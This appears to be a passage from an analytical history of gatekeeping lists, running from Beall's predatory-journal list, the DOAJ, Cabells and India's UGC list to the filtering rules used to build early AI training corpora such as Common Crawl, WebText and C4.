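In February 2013 news broke that the Canadian Center of Science and Education, a publisher on the list, was threatening to sue Beall. It wanted him to remove its name and pay $10,000 in legal fees and damages. Within two weeks of the report, Beall announced an appeals board. Barnaby Hughes, who served on the board until November 2016, believes the threat was the immediate cause of its creation. His memoir, *Peer-reviewing the Publishers* (Hughes), is the fullest account of how the board worked.

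Beall had planned to have three people advise him on appeals, but four volunteered and he accepted them all. Publishers could email him an appeal explaining why they should be removed from the list, at most once every 60 days. He forwarded each appeal to the advisers, usually with some of his own evidence, and they recommended keeping or removing the entry. Beall made the final decision. He asked the advisers to "be like peer-reviewers" and didn't tell publishers who they were.

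Publishers had to follow the 60-day rule, but Beall had no deadline. One publisher complained that he had ignored its appeal for four months. A lawyer for another journal said its manager had written twice in May 2015, and the board didn't see the case until the following January. In June 2015, Beall admitted to Hughes that he was having trouble "keeping up with everything".

Over nearly four years the board received 19 appeals from 18 publishers, a tiny share of those on the list. Hughes did not keep every member's comments and seldom says what Beall did afterwards. The recommendations he records went against the publisher in 14 cases and leaned in its favour in three. The board split on one appeal, and he gives no recommendation for another. The three favourable cases were all among the first four appeals, which came in the spring and early summer of 2013. The members may have grown stricter,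 or later publishers may have had weaker cases.

Some of Beall's decisions were easy. A Filipino publisher advertised escort services on its website and used the same serial number for two journals. Another journal presented itself as American but published only authors from Africa and Asia, and it listed Tony Montana, the gangster in the film *Scarface*, as the editor of its Arabic section.

Other decisions are harder to defend. The members found no major problem with an African publisher of more than 100 journals, but recommended keeping it on the list because its scholarship was poor. Hughes thought a small Canadian journal "isn't predatory, just low-quality", but his colleagues voted to keep it listed. One of them had noticed that a member of its editorial board had been dead for four years. In the first appeal, four academics had complained about an Eastern European publisher, mostly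 because of its conferences. Its journals did not charge authors, and both recommendations that Hughes kept favoured the publisher.

### The publisher that appealed twice

Hughes doesn't name the only publisher that appealed twice, but the dates and details fit MDPI, a large open-access company based in Switzerland with offices in China. In this case Beall had published seven reasons for the listing, in nearly 900 words, according to infoDOCKET's *Jeffrey Beall Adds Chinese Publisher to His List of Questionable Publishers* (2014). Among other things, he accused MDPI of adding Nobel laureates to its boards without permission and publishing controversial papers to attract attention. MDPI denied the charges and asked the university's chancellor to intervene, as Poynder (2015) recounts in *The Open Access Interviews*, but the university would not investigate the listing.

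MDPI first appealed in April 2014, sending eight pages that answered Beall's criteria one by one. The Open Access Scholarly Publishers Association, a trade body to which MDPI belonged, had just cleared the company after an inquiry but did not explain its reasoning. Hughes was disappointed that MDPI had not answered the specific charges in Beall's blog post, and recommended keeping it on the list "pending further information".

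That November, MDPI founder Shu-Kun Lin wrote to Beall offering money and help if he removed the company from his list. Beall took this as an offer to pay for removal. Lin told Poynder that he had meant to help Beall run the list more professionally.

The second appeal, in October 2015, included three pages of replies to the board's anonymous comments. These replies are Hughes's only evidence that Beall passed the comments on. Hughes now found the answers to the blog post "generally convincing", and he concedes that the publisher "rightly noted" that his first recommendation rested on a presumption of guilt. He also learned from the appeal that Beall had not shown the board all the relevant documents. Two board members wanted to accept the appeal, a third suggested delisting the publisher but not the journal with the most retractions, and the fourth voted to reject the appeal.

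Beall removed MDPI from his list on 27 October 2015, after 20 months. In a later blog post, which RealKM reprinted as *Instead of a Peer Review, Reviewer Sends Warning to Authors*, he said he had followed the board's recommendation but still urged researchers to consider more reputable publishers. He had told Poynder earlier in 2015 that the firm belonged on the list, so the board could change a decision even when Beall disagreed. But the board, working from an incomplete file, had first asked the publisher to disprove the charges.

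### Bohannon's sting

Appeals could correct only single entries. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon tested the list on a larger scale for *Science*, using a fake paper about a cancer drug made from lichen. He wrote a program that produced hundreds of versions with different molecules, lichens, cancer cells and invented African authors, but the same mistakes. For example, according to a caption, the drug's effect depended on the dose, but the graph showed the same effect at every dose. Unlike the comparison cells, the treated cells had also been exposed to alcohol, which kills cells.

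Bohannon drew his targets from Beall's list and the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), the best-known allowlist of such journals. He kept publishers with a suitable English-language journal that charged authors on acceptance. That left 304 publishers: 121 only on Beall's list, 167 only in the DOAJ and 16 in both. He sent the paper to one journal at each.

By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. The rest had not decided or seemed to be abandoned. Only 36 journals sent comments that identified any of the scientific problems, and 16 of those accepted the paper anyway. Among journals that reached a decision, 82 per cent of those from publishers on Beall's list accepted the paper, compared with 45 per cent of those from publishers in the DOAJ. Journals published by Elsevier, Sage and Wolters Kluwer, three of the industry's biggest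 companies, also accepted it.

Bohannon concluded that Beall was good at spotting poor quality control. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, pointed to the other 18 per cent in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013). He argued that Beall was "falsely accusing nearly one in five" on the basis of appearances, and should not list a publisher without evidence of wrongdoing. Like the court's error figure for web filters, this false-positive rate is a share of the entries on the list, not of all sound publishers.

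Davis's figure is a reason for caution about the list, but a publisher's response to one paper isn't enough to show whether it is predatory. A company that rejects a bad paper may still hide its fees or invent its editors, and an editor at a decent company may accept a bad paper by mistake. MDPI's journal *Cancers* rejected the fake paper, and Beall added MDPI to his list four months after the results came out.

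Critics also complained that Bohannon had tested no subscription journals, so his results could not show that open access was worse. Others thought he had inflated the acceptance rate by using a list of suspected offenders. Bohannon replied in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post Open Access Sting* (2013) that this would matter only if the DOAJ's journals had done well. The results also weakened the case for replacing Beall's list with an allowlist. A commenter on Davis's article reported that Web of Science, the descendant of Garfield's citation index, covered only 3 of the journals that accepted the paper and 36 of those that rejected it. By that count, a strict allowlist was far more reliable than the DOAJ, but it left out 62 journals that had correctly rejected the paper.

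### The case against Beall, and against blocklists

Beall gathered the evidence, judged it and decided the appeals. "I made the decisions," he told the *Chronicle*. Watson (2017), in *Beall's list of predatory open access journals*, admits that the method was subjective and not transparent, but says that as a journal editor he found Beall "rarely wrong". He also argues that the list was hard to challenge seriously because publishers could appeal and were sometimes removed. But according to Hughes, some appeals went unanswered for months and the board did not always see the full evidence, which makes that defence less convincing.

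Many librarians also distrusted Beall because he opposed the open-access movement itself. In 2013 he called it "anti-corporatist" and blamed it for creating predatory publishers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Deceptive Publishing*, by the librarian Rick Anderson, argues that this hostility is the only plausible reason why Beall left out deceptive subscription journals. Elsevier, for instance, had published an apparently independent medical journal that actually promoted a drug company's products. Beall answered that author fees create a conflict of interest, because a journal loses revenue when it rejects a paper. Bohannon's results fit that concern, which applies only to journals that charge authors. Heather Joseph, who led a coalition promoting open access, told the *Chronicle* that fewer than 40 per cent of open-access journals did so.

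Publishers in poorer countries had other reasons to complain. The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) noted that some of Beall's criteria, such as a lack of geographic diversity on the board or absence from standard directories, are common problems among journals in low- and middle-income countries. A journal like Benítez-Bribiesca's in Mexico could therefore be penalised again for its absence from indexes. Yeates adds that Beall treated poor English as evidence of poor quality and listed a service whose site was entirely in Arabic, with no sign that he had consulted anyone who could read it. Beall also called Hyderabad, in India, "one of the most corrupt cities on earth" and told researchers to be especially wary of businesses there. Yeates found no similar generalisations in Beall's posts about publishers in Russia.

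Bohannon's data suggest that Beall was right to see a concentration of bad journals in India, where 64 accepted the fake paper and 15 rejected it, compared with 29 and 26 in the United States. Scientists in poorer countries were also among the victims. Aline Noutcha, a Nigerian biologist, thought a journal would publish her mosquito study for free, and learned of a $150 fee only after it accepted the paper. A warning would have helped her, but honest Indian publishers still deserved to be judged on their own conduct.

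Cameron Neylon, a professor of research communications at Curtin University in Australia, rejected all blocklists. In a February 2017 post on the LSE Impact Blog, he argued that they are always incomplete because someone has to misbehave before being listed, whereas an allowlist is complete by definition because it records everyone who has passed a check. He also thought blocklists were vulnerable to lawsuits. A publisher that sues over an unfair blocklist may get the whole list taken down, but one that sues over an unfair allowlist wants to join it and so has a reason to want it to survive. Finally, he argued that blocklists impose collective guilt and discriminate against newcomers. He saw nothing wrong with criticising a single publisher openly, with evidence.

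A reader replied that, by Neylon's logic, an empty allowlist would also be complete. If the aim is to identify every legitimate publisher, an allowlist will always miss some. While Beall's list was still running, Anderson had argued that an author can't tell whether a journal missing from an allowlist is dishonest, new or still waiting for a decision. Blocklists can also be used to find mistakes in allowlists. According to Anderson, the researcher Walt Crawford used Beall's list to find just over 900 questionable journals in the DOAJ. Beall warned that dishonest authors look for the journal on an allowlist that is easiest to publish in, because they get the same credit as for the hardest.

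Neylon's claim about completeness is mostly a matter of definition. His point about legal remedies is stronger, and it doesn't depend on Beall's personal failings, many of which a better-run blocklist could avoid. Anderson proposed that a blocklist's owner should give reasons for every entry, apply the same criteria to subscription journals, and publicly explain rejected appeals, removals and errors. He acknowledged that this would cost a good deal and that even a careful owner would probably face lawsuits.

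### The closure

On 15 January 2017 the blog went blank. Cabell's, a Texas company that sells journal lists, tweeted that "threats & politics" had forced Beall to close it, according to infoDOCKET's *Librarian's List of 'Predatory' Journals Reportedly Removed Due to 'Threats And Politics'* (2017). The university called the closure his personal decision, according to Times Higher Education's *Beall's list closure a 'boon for predatory publishers'*. Beall did not comment publicly until June, when he wrote that he had shut the blog while facing "intense pressure" from the university and "fearing for my job".

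The university replied that it knew of nobody there who had asked Beall to take the blog down. It also said that his research on predatory publishers had never jeopardized his tenured post, according to Times Higher Education's *Journals blacklist creator blames university for website closure* (2017). In *Open access, power, and privilege*, Shea Swauger, his direct supervisor since July 2015, denied ever pressuring Beall or threatening his job, and said he would support Beall if he restarted the list.

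According to the *Chronicle*, Beall added Frontiers, a large Swiss publisher, to his list in October 2015, the month he removed MDPI. He cited "wide disapproval from scientists", and critics pointed to a Frontiers paper questioning whether HIV causes AIDS. Other researchers defended the company. That December, Frontiers executive Frederick Fenter flew to Denver to urge Beall's university to punish him. About a year later, after further complaints from Frontiers, the university opened a research misconduct case against Beall, and he took the list down almost immediately. The case lasted seven months, carried a threat of dismissal and ended with "no findings".

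Beall had good reason to fear for his job once the case opened, even if nobody asked him to close the blog. According to the *Chronicle*'s dates, the investigation was still under way in June, when the university said his job had never been at risk. Frontiers had found a way to challenge its listing without going through the appeals board. Cabell's later examined the company and found that it qualified for neither its allowlist nor the blocklist it began selling that June. By then, a researcher in Europe had put a copy of Beall's list back online, withholding his name because he feared similar threats.

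## Journal lists after Beall, 2014 to 2026

Most complaints about Beall were essentially that one man was judging thousands of publishers on evidence few others could see. Later lists relied on volunteers, a company's staff, a government regulator and, most recently, a trained classifier. The largest of these projects, an allowlist, began before Beall closed his blog.

### The directory that started again

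The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) opened in 2003 with about 300 journals and checked little more than whether their articles were free to read. By 2014 it listed around 10,000, and Bohannon had shown that many of them would publish a fake paper. *Revistas removidas do Directory of Open Access Journals* (Andrade, Campos and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2014 the DOAJ raised its criteria from 17 to 58 and told more than 99 per cent of its journals to reapply. The DOAJ had announced this plan in December 2012, ten months before Bohannon's article, so the article did not prompt the plan, though it may have added urgency.

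On 9 May 2016 the DOAJ removed every journal that had not re-applied. Frantsvåg (2019), in *The DOAJ Spring Cleaning 2016 and What Was Removed*, compared the DOAJ's files from before and after and counted 2,859 removals, about a quarter of the directory. No review had found fault with these journals, though one later article called them "dubious". Losing the listing still mattered because, for example, Norwegian publication funds normally refund an author's fee only if the DOAJ lists the journal.

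The DOAJ said it had emailed each journal's contact at least four times and extended the deadline twice. In its announcement, which Price (2016) reprinted in *Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) Removing 3300 Titles From Database Today*, it also invited the removed journals to reapply at any time. But small publishers were much more likely to miss the deadline. Those with a single journal lost 32.5 per cent of their titles, while those with more than 100 lost 1.3 per cent. If the losses had fallen at random, a publisher with four journals would have had a 0.246⁴ chance of losing them all, or about 0.4 per cent, but 10 of the 96 publishers of that size did. The DOAJ suspected that it had out-of-date addresses for many small publishers.

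### What the DOAJ publishes, and what it keeps back

Invest in Open Infrastructure's *DOAJ (Directory of Open Access Journals)* reports that more than 100 volunteers review applications to the directory. It also lists Google Scholar and OpenAI among the services that the directory interacts with. The DOAJ publishes its criteria and a log that gives the date and reason for each removal. A journal with a broken web address can re-apply as soon as it fixes the problem, but other journals have to wait six months. The DOAJ can also refuse applications for up to three years from a publisher that breaches good practice.

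Andrade and colleagues sorted the 7,053 removals in the log between March 2014 and January 2026 by reason. The total seems to leave out the mass removal of 2016, since the busiest year, 2017, had only 1,374. About 16 per cent of the journals had closed or merged, and 13 per cent had a wrong or dead web address. Another 59 per cent fell into a catch-all group that runs from missing a basic criterion to suspected misconduct, so an honest journal that forgot to post a policy is grouped with one that faked its peer review. The DOAJ worries that people will assume any removed journal is "predatory", which may explain the vague wording.

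This vagueness affects some regions more than others. Andrade and colleagues calculate that 77 per cent of the removals of Asian journals were in the catch-all group, compared with 46 per cent of European ones. The team, which includes the DOAJ's ambassador in Brazil, wants the directory to standardise the reasons it gives for removals.

The DOAJ does not publish its rejections. It let Frantsvåg, a former member of its advisory board, study 50,367 of them on condition that he kept the data confidential. In *Reasons journals are not found in DOAJ* (Frantsvåg, 2026), he removed repeats, bogus applications and journals that were later accepted. That left 25,050 rejected journals, more than the 22,640 the directory listed in February 2026.

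Frantsvåg searched the reviewers' comments for key phrases, so his counts are rough. The most common problems were missing or contradictory copyright information (9,580 journals), links that did not lead to the information requested (9,390) and faulty ISSNs, the numbers that identify periodicals (6,909). Reviewers called the journal or its publisher predatory in only 722 comments, and mentioned false claims about indexing or made-up metrics in 1,504. Frantsvåg concludes that many of the rejected journals lack money and expertise and could meet the criteria with help.

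| Country | Share of rejected journals | Share of listed journals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.8% | 0.2% | 7.7 |
| India | 10.1% | 1.8% | 5.6 |
| Türkiye | 7.6% | 2.9% | 2.6 |
| Indonesia | 27.2% | 11.6% | 2.3 |
| Spain | 1.7% | 4.4% | 0.4 |
| United Kingdom | 1.7% | 10.0% | 0.2 |

The language figures follow a similar pattern. Journals that name Indonesian or Turkish first among their languages are about two and a half times as common among rejected journals as among listed ones, while those that name English first are almost equally common in both groups. Frantsvåg thinks some editors may struggle with the application form and its instructions. The ratios don't show whether the rejected journals were treated unfairly or were weaker. The DOAJ does list journals from poorer countries, including more from Indonesia than from the United Kingdom, and in 2025 it funded training for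 Turkish editors.

### One appeal, from start to finish

In January 2025 the DOAJ removed Verfassungsblog, a German site that publishes short analyses by legal scholars. The site's editors published their appeal and the DOAJ's reply in *Access Denied* (2025), so outsiders can follow the dispute.

The DOAJ removed the site without warning. In later emails, the DOAJ's reviewer objected that the site did not send every article to at least two outside reviewers, used hyperlinks instead of reference lists and no longer showed its fee policy where it had said it would. The reviewer also wrote that blog posts were not scholarly work. One objection appeared only in the last email, which left the editors unsure what they had to answer. The editors replied that German law journals seldom use outside review, so requiring it would exclude nearly all of them. They added that Germany's highest courts cited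 the site's articles and that its format had not changed since the DOAJ first accepted it.

The appeals committee upheld the removal at the end of May. It apologised for not examining the site more thoroughly at the start, and said the DOAJ was considering whether review by editors might be enough for some law journals. The decision could cost Verfassungsblog funding. It gets money from 58 libraries and other institutions, mostly on yearly contracts, and funders often insist on a DOAJ listing. A reader then pointed out that the DOAJ's public log gave a different reason for the removal. It said the site had not published enough articles that year, although the DOAJ's own reviewer had complained about the site's daily posts.

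This was better than an appeal to Beall, who had no deadline and did not have to explain his decisions in writing. But the editors still had to guess at the case against them, and the public record was apparently wrong. The publisher of several removed journals makes a similar complaint in Informing Science Institute's *What's Going On with DOAJ*, saying that DOAJ editors from other fields removed journals that met the published criteria, then rejected one of them each time it re-applied.

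Reapplying is probably the more useful remedy for most journals. According to the counts in Frantsvåg's appendix, about one in five journals that the DOAJ rejected later got in.

### Cabells and the comparison of four lists

Cabells employs staff to judge journals for its blocklist and charges for access. The list covers subscription journals as well as open-access ones, which addresses one of the main objections to Beall's list. But scientists whose universities don't subscribe to Cabells can't check a journal against the list before sending it a paper.

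Strinzel, Severin and colleagues (2019), in *Blacklists and Whitelists To Tackle Predatory Publishing*, compared Cabells' blocklist and allowlist, the DOAJ and the revived copy of Beall's list, using data from December 2018. They also broke the lists' rules into 198 criteria and judged how hard each would be to check.

| List | Who ran it | Journals | Criteria that one source can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
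| Beall's list, revived | An anonymous academic | 1,404, plus 1,205 publishers | 31% |
| Cabells blocklist | Company staff | 10,671 | 35% |
| Cabells allowlist | Company staff | 11,057 | 47% |
| DOAJ | Volunteers and about 15 staff | 12,357 | 77% |

Beall's and Cabells' blocklists had only 234 journals in common, but this understates their agreement because Beall often listed a publisher without naming its journals. Of the 473 publishers on Cabells' blocklist, 296 were also on Beall's. Seventy-two journals were on both a blocklist and an allowlist.

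Some of those contradictions were mistakes. After Cabells told the researchers that it had corrected internal errors, they repeated the analysis using a list with 347 fewer journals, a reduction of about 3 per cent. The number of contradictory entries fell to 61, according to *Correction for Strinzel et al.* (2022). The researchers could not check a newer edition because the price had risen tenfold. Cabells had good reason to charge for a list that cost money to compile, but few outsiders will check it for errors at that price.

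The choice of blocklist can change which papers get credit in research funding. In Flanders, analysts screened a register of publications used to allocate funding, first with Beall's lists and a year later with Cabells' blocklist. *Identifying publications in questionable journals in the context of performance-based research funding* reports that Beall's lists matched 185 journals and 501 papers from 2006 to 2015. Cabells' blocklist matched 65 journals and 91 papers from 2007 to 2016. The two periods share nine years, so changes in where researchers published can't explain much of the drop.

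A more basic weakness was that only 23 of the 198 criteria dealt with peer review, and more than half of those required a subjective judgement. A dishonest publisher can copy a licence statement from another website in minutes, whereas checking whether two competent people read a paper takes real work. Dishonest publishers can therefore use public criteria that are easy to meet, such as having a licence statement, as a guide to what to fake. Yeates suggested asking game theorists to look for such loopholes before anyone adopted a new scheme, and replacing the single cut-off with a graded scale.

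Experts have not fully settled what such a scale should measure. In 2019, 43 of them from ten countries agreed on a definition of predatory journals, which Šamárek and Martinek (2025) quote in *Unveiling the Predators*. The definition covers false information, poor editorial practice, lack of transparency and aggressive solicitation, but does not name peer review.

### India's national list

The University Grants Commission (UGC), India's national regulator for universities, kept a list of approved journals, and publishing in them counted towards hiring and promotion. Universities could recommend journals for the list, which may have let some academics get approval for bad journals in which they had already published.

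*A critical analysis of the 'UGC-approved list of journals'* (Patwardhan, Nagarkar and colleagues, 2018) assessed 1,009 journals from a random sample of 1,336, drawn from the 5,699 that universities had recommended. Only 112 met the UGC's criteria, The Hindu reported. According to Careers360's *88% UGC approved Journals 'Low Quality'*, about 35 per cent lacked correct basic information such as an address or editors' names, and another 52 per cent had problems such as false ISSNs, invented impact factors or editors with poor credentials. The sample included only journals recommended by universities, so the failure rate doesn't apply to journals that reached the list by other routes.

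Publishers had got journals approved by making claims that the regulator could easily have checked. In May 2018, after a committee re-examined the titles, the UGC removed 4,305 journals. Science Chronicle's *UGC removes 4,305 journals from White list, including the Lancet Public Health* (2018) reports that these included *The Lancet Public Health*, which was removed by mistake, and many long-standing journals of scientific societies. In an interview for The Scholarly Kitchen's *India's Fight Against Predatory Journals* (2020), Patwardhan spoke of "over 3,000 predatory journals" among those removed. Either his figure was imprecise or many of the 4,305 were not predatory.

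A stricter list, UGC-CARE, took over in 2019. Kaushik (2025) reports in *UGC-CARE list scrapped, institutions free to identify quality journals* that researchers complained the list was over-centralised, slow and secretive, and still contained predatory journals. The University Grants Commission (2025) ended it on 11 February 2025 and promised "suggestive parameters" to help academics choose journals for themselves. Research watchdogs objected that quality would suffer, according to Times Higher Education's *End to approved journal list 'blow' to Indian research quality* (2025).

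In June 2025 the UGC approved the advice and decided to keep the final 1,474 titles online for reference, as it announced the next month in *UGC Suggestive Parameters For Choosing Peer Reviewed Journals* (2025). Universities can still use the list as a simple rule, but it will not include journals founded since then and will keep any that have gone bad. In December 2025 the UGC was still asking universities how the advice was working, in its *Request for Feedback on implementation of Suggestive Parameters* (2025). Under the new arrangement, a journal that wants recognition has to persuade each university separately.

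### Delisting by the citation indexes

In 2023 Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, dropped 86 journals from the index's main collection. Šamárek and Martinek quote its explanation that a journal "does not meet one or more of the quality criteria". Anyone can search the current list, and people with an account can download monthly records of additions and removals. They can find out that a journal was removed, but not which criteria it failed.

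When Clarivate removed *Cureus*, a very large medical journal, a spokesperson also did not say which of its 24 quality criteria the journal had failed, according to a news report quoted in the forum thread *Scientific research journals and publishers*. The journal lost its impact factor, the citation average that many universities use to judge their staff. Clarivate says it has a responsibility to act when a journal falls short, and that it is looking for ways to be more transparent about removals.

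Elsevier discloses a little more about why it removes journals from its rival index, Scopus. AcademicJobs' *Scopus February 2026 Journal Delistings* reports that the stated grounds for removing seven journals that month included publication concerns, outlier behaviour and editorial issues. Scopus stops adding new articles from a delisted journal but keeps the old ones, whereas the DOAJ also removes the journal's existing article records. Scopus's rule is therefore better for scientists who published sound papers years before a journal went bad, but it also leaves the bad papers in the index for readers to find.

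Šamárek and Martinek describe paper mills, fraudulent businesses that sell authorship and get papers into indexes by placing them in journals the indexes already cover. The mills' networks involve hundreds of journals and thousands of authors, and they are growing faster than the measures against them. An editor who examines one journal at a time will miss many of the links, so Šamárek and Martinek propose mapping shared authors and circular citations across journals.

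Other fraudsters hijack a genuine journal. They copy its name, logo and ISSN onto a new website, or take over its original web address, then collect fees from authors who think the site is real. Looking up the title in an allowlist doesn't expose the fraud, because the genuine journal is listed there. An author would also have to compare the web address with the listed one, and even that fails if the hijackers have taken over the original address. The DOAJ catches some copied identities when a journal applies for listing, because it rejects ISSNs that belong to other titles.

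### A classifier for questionable journals

The DOAJ's volunteers can't keep up by hand with about 22,600 journals and thousands of applications a year. In August 2025 the computer scientists Han Zhuang, Lizheng Liang and Daniel Acuña described a classifier in *Science Advances* that could help. They trained it on 12,869 journals in the DOAJ and 2,536 that the directory had removed for questionable practices. It uses evidence from websites, editorial boards and citations, including authors' publication records and how often they cite themselves.

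The team then ran the classifier on 15,191 journals from Unpaywall, a directory of free research papers. It flagged 1,437. Experts checked some of these, and the team estimated that 1,092 were questionable and 345 were not, according to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect 'predatory' journals*. The classifier also missed about 1,780 questionable journals. These numbers yield three different rates:

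- 24 per cent of the flagged journals were honest (345 of 1,437).
- 2.8 per cent of the honest journals got a flag (345 of 12,319).
- 38 per cent of the questionable journals got a flag (1,092 of 2,872).

The second rate sounds reassuring, but a journal's accusers need to know the first, which depends heavily on how common bad journals are. Let p be the share of bad journals in a collection, s the share of them that the classifier catches and f the share of honest journals that it flags. The honest share of all flagged journals is then

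f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp].

The table applies the study's values, s = 0.38 and f = 0.028, to collections of 10,000 journals. The first row uses the proportion of bad journals the team estimated for its own sample.

| Bad journals in the collection | Bad journals flagged | Honest journals flagged | Honest share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.9% | 719 | 227 | 24% |
| 5% | 190 | 266 | 58% |
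| 1% | 38 | 277 | 88% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row, but when fewer than about 7 per cent of the journals are bad, most of those it flags are legitimate. Indexes that have already screened their journals may well fall below that level. *Editorial Predictors of the Discontinuation of Open Access Scientific Journals in Scopus* examined 8,730 journals that were in both Scopus and the DOAJ, 58 of which Scopus had discontinued by June 2025. If those 58 were the only bad ones, the classifier would catch about 22 of them and wrongly flag about 243 other journals.

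A person therefore has to check each flag before anyone acts on it. In University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025), Acuña likewise recommends the tool only for a first pass. It could still save reviewers a lot of work. In the table's last row, they would examine 315 journals instead of 10,000, though they would find only 38 of the 100 bad ones.

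Jennifer Byrne, a research-integrity specialist at the University of Sydney, told Lius in *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time* that publishers might find the tool harder to game because it combines so many signals. Some of those signals could also count against honest new journals. For example, a new journal in a country with few established scientists will tend to have authors with short publication records. The classifier was trained on the DOAJ's decisions, so it may repeat any unfairness in them. It shows which features led to a flag, so a journal would have something specific to dispute, but the team has not released it to the public.

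The worked example also assumes that error rates stay the same when the collection changes, which can be badly wrong. Another detector, trained on the websites of journals from blocklists and allowlists, scored 0.98 out of 1 on a combined measure of missed journals and false alarms. Teixeira da Silva and colleagues then tried it on 50 leading business journals chosen by the *Financial Times*, and Šamárek and Martinek report that it marked 44 of them as suspected predatory journals.

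## The first web-scale training corpora, 2018 to 2022

MEDLINE's reviewers read the journals they judged, and Beall looked at publishers' websites, but the small teams that built the first large training corpora had hundreds of millions of pages to sort. They relied on proxies, which were features that a program could measure and that they hoped indicated good writing. Their programs counted links from other sites, votes on Reddit or forbidden words, or measured how closely a page resembled text the team already trusted. The Reddit users who voted and the people who wrote the word list did not know they were selecting text for AI.

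### Common Crawl and the count of links

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after leaving Google, because he worried that Google's store of web data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". He wanted researchers and small companies to have the kind of crawl that only large search engines had. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer and read its forum to find out how the organisation chooses pages.

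For some years Common Crawl relied on lists of addresses that other organisations donated, especially a search start-up called blekko. The donations dwindled, and a crawler that simply follows links picks up a lot of spam. In 2017 Common Crawl therefore began to rank domains by harmonic centrality, the measure that puts the Essex clinic at a disadvantage because so few sites link to it. In symbols, the score of a site x is

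H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x), summed over every other site y,

where d(y, x) is the shortest distance from y to x in links. A site with no path to x adds nothing.

Imagine a web of eight sites. Three blogs link to a newspaper, which links to clinic A. Two village websites link to clinic B.

| Site | Sites with a path to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Three blogs, one link away | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Clinic A | The newspaper, one link away, and three blogs, two links away | 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ = 2.5 |
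| Clinic B | Two village websites, one link away | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Each blog or village website | None | 0 |

Clinic A scores higher than clinic B with half as many direct links, because the blogs that link to the newspaper also count. The clinics' own writing does not affect the score. Harmonic centrality weights sites only by distance, whereas Google's better-known PageRank gives more weight to links from important sites. The crawl engineer told Baack that harmonic centrality was better at avoiding spam.

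Common Crawl gives each page its domain's score, adds points if the crawler has not fetched the page for some time, and then fetches the highest-scoring pages until it fills a monthly quota. In August 2023 it was choosing from a database of 25 billion addresses. The database is also skewed towards well-linked sites. In late 2018, for example, Common Crawl looked for new addresses in the sitemaps and news feeds of sites from the 60 million highest-ranking domains.

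Baack found that about half the addresses in each crawl had appeared in an earlier one. Every crawl includes Wikipedia, while low-scoring sites appear in some crawls and not others. The crawler will never find a page whose only links are on Facebook, which blocks it. It also runs on servers in the United States, so multilingual websites often send it the English version. Baack concludes that the crawl is less likely to include communities with little presence online. He infers this from how the process works and did not measure which communities were missing, but the inference is plausible. However, Common Crawl notes that even highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented among the pages it captures, because the crawler obeys robots.txt and tries not to overload their servers.

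Apart from spam, Common Crawl's staff avoid judging content. The director gave the example of a researcher who needs hate speech left in to measure it in a country. This is a sensible policy for an archive, but it leaves AI developers to decide what is fit for training, and many have treated the crawl as a copy of the whole internet. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 had been trained on some filtered version of Common Crawl.

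Site owners can look up their rank. Common Crawl has published the scores in bulk since 2017, and its *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) announced a tool for following one domain's rank over time. Baack recommended that the organisation also create a formal way to request changes to the crawl. Common Crawl (2026) reports that marketers compare their clients' ranks with those of competitors and look for links from central sites, hoping to appear more often in training data. As with clinic A, one such link may raise a site's rank more than dozens from isolated sites.

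### WebText and the votes on Reddit

OpenAI wanted about 40 gigabytes of good text for GPT-2, the language model it announced in February 2019. Its researchers wrote that filtering a whole web crawl by hand would be "exceptionally expensive" (quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*). Instead, they used the choices of Reddit users, who post links and vote them up or down, to build a corpus called WebText (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*).

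A program collected the outside pages linked from any post with at least three karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes. OpenAI's researchers took this score as a sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". A post starts with one point from its own author, so two upvotes from other users could be enough to include a page.

The links ran up to December 2017, according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*. OpenAI removed Wikipedia, duplicate pages and non-English pages, and applied cleaning rules that it did not disclose. It kept the corpus private, so outsiders have had to study OpenWebText, an open imitation. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that 1 per cent of OpenWebText's 311,000 domains supplied 75 per cent of its documents. The BBC and *The Guardian* supplied the most, at about 1.5 per cent each.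 The paper also cites figures from 2016, when 71 per cent of Reddit's users were male and 59 per cent were between 18 and 29.

Reddit's voters looked for reasons to keep a page, as Asheim wanted librarians to do, though some no doubt voted on the headline alone. But a page that nobody posted had no chance. Three friends with accounts could also have gamed the rule to admit any page they liked, but they had no reason to try, because OpenAI published the rule more than a year after the last link was collected. Later corpora that copied the method did not have this protection.

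### C4 and the list of bad words

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how Google's researchers made the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, by filtering the whole of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Their program kept a line only if it had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. It dropped any page with fewer than five sentences, a rule that *Olmo 3* still applied six years later. It also dropped any page containing a curly bracket, because the symbol appears in code but not in ordinary writing.

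The program also kept only pages with at least a 0.99 probability of being in English, so the Essex clinic's page, with its Polish summary, would very likely have been excluded. It removed any page containing even one entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces this list to a search engine, whose staff wanted to keep the words out of its autocompletions. A mistake does little harm in autocompletion, because the user just types the rest of the word, but in C4 the same mistake removes a whole page.

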